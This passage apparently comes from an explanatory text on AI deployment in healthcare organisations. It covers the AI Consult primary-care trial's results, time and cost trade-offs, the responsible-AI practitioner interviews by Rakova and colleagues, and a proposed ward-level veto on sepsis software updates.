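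The tool did improve the records. Expert reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had AI Consult. A clinic manager needs to know both this result, which is in the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), and the announcement's further finding that short-term outcomes didn't change significantly.

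Several things could explain why better decisions on paper didn't clearly help patients. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever the clinician writes. Penda's standards were already fairly high, and the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The researchers also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in 28.4%.

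Rare benefits are particularly hard to measure. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in a baby. A specialist confirmed the defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says. One such case doesn't visibly change an average over 9,000 patients, and the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions. But a single success can't show that the tool is worth having, because nobody hears about the patients for whom it made no difference.

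### When the organisation wants speed and the user needs time

In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool had checked the record most often. If visits ran back to back, a clinician could see about 29 patients in an eight-hour shift instead of 37. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, which works out to about 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time per error prevented. The tool also prevented other kinds of error, so the extra time seems worthwhile, but a clinic with a full waiting room might still decide that it can't spare the time.

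In the trial, however, the median time was 11 minutes in both groups. Neither figure will necessarily apply elsewhere, so a hospital should measure the time on its own wards before promising its managers any savings.

Speed matters to users as well as managers. Penda chose a quick model over slower ones that reason better, because advice is useless if it arrives after the clinician has decided. Users' and managers' needs conflict when an organisation takes time that users need for checking and uses it for something else. In the earlier example, nurses needed 22.5 hours to check 135 sepsis alarms at ten minutes each. If managers allow only half that time, nurses must either skip half the alarms or check each in five minutes, and redesigning the alert won't restore the lost time.

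Herrmann observes that people may willingly put effort into staying in control, even when it is inefficient, as long as they feel the benefit. But he also accepts efficiency as a legitimate aim and notes that oversight can cause stress. Managers and staff therefore have to agree on how much checking is worthwhile. Writing the time for it into the requirement would help, for example by specifying that a ward won't switch on the alerts unless it has enough nurses to answer them within ten minutes.

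An organisation's interest in saving money can support these requirements or work against them. In the trial, the language model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would save roughly $44,000. This figure excludes the cost of the engineers, the coaching and the staff who monitor the tool, which seem to have been a large part of what made it work. A manager who cut those costs to save more could end up with a cheap tool that clinicians ignore.

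Korom and colleagues also found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Many patients expect to leave with medicine. A clinic that judges itself by how many patients it keeps could see needless antibiotics as good service and alerts against them as a nuisance.

### Who is rewarded for raising a problem?

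The companies that build AI have their own incentives. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who worked at least partly on making AI products fairer or more accountable. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone.

Most interviewees described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or legal threats. One tactic was to ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organisation. Some volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, at some risk to their careers. In several companies, managers created a paid team only after volunteers had found something. Other volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews. Most interviewees lacked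 measures that captured its effects, since preventing harm to patients is harder to count than releasing features.

These interviews took place in late 2019, mostly with people working in the United States. The interviewees cared about the subject and had often recommended one another, so they may have been more frustrated than their colleagues. Many companies have since created official roles for this work, but the conflict remains if the person in the role still depends on a manager who gets a bonus for releasing early.

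Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where participants recommended that people at every level of an organisation should be able to veto a project. Such a power could easily go unused, because a junior engineer who blocks a release may be passed over for promotion even if the objection is accepted. A veto that anybody can use for any reason would also bring work to a halt.

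A narrower version seems practical. The hospital could let the senior nurse on each ward block an update to the sepsis software for 14 days by naming a specific danger, such as alerts that no longer reach agency staff. The supplier would have to answer in writing, and a review board that doesn't report to the project's manager would decide whether to install the update. The hospital should also publish how often nurses block updates. If nobody has blocked one after two years and a dozen updates, the board should ask the nurses why.
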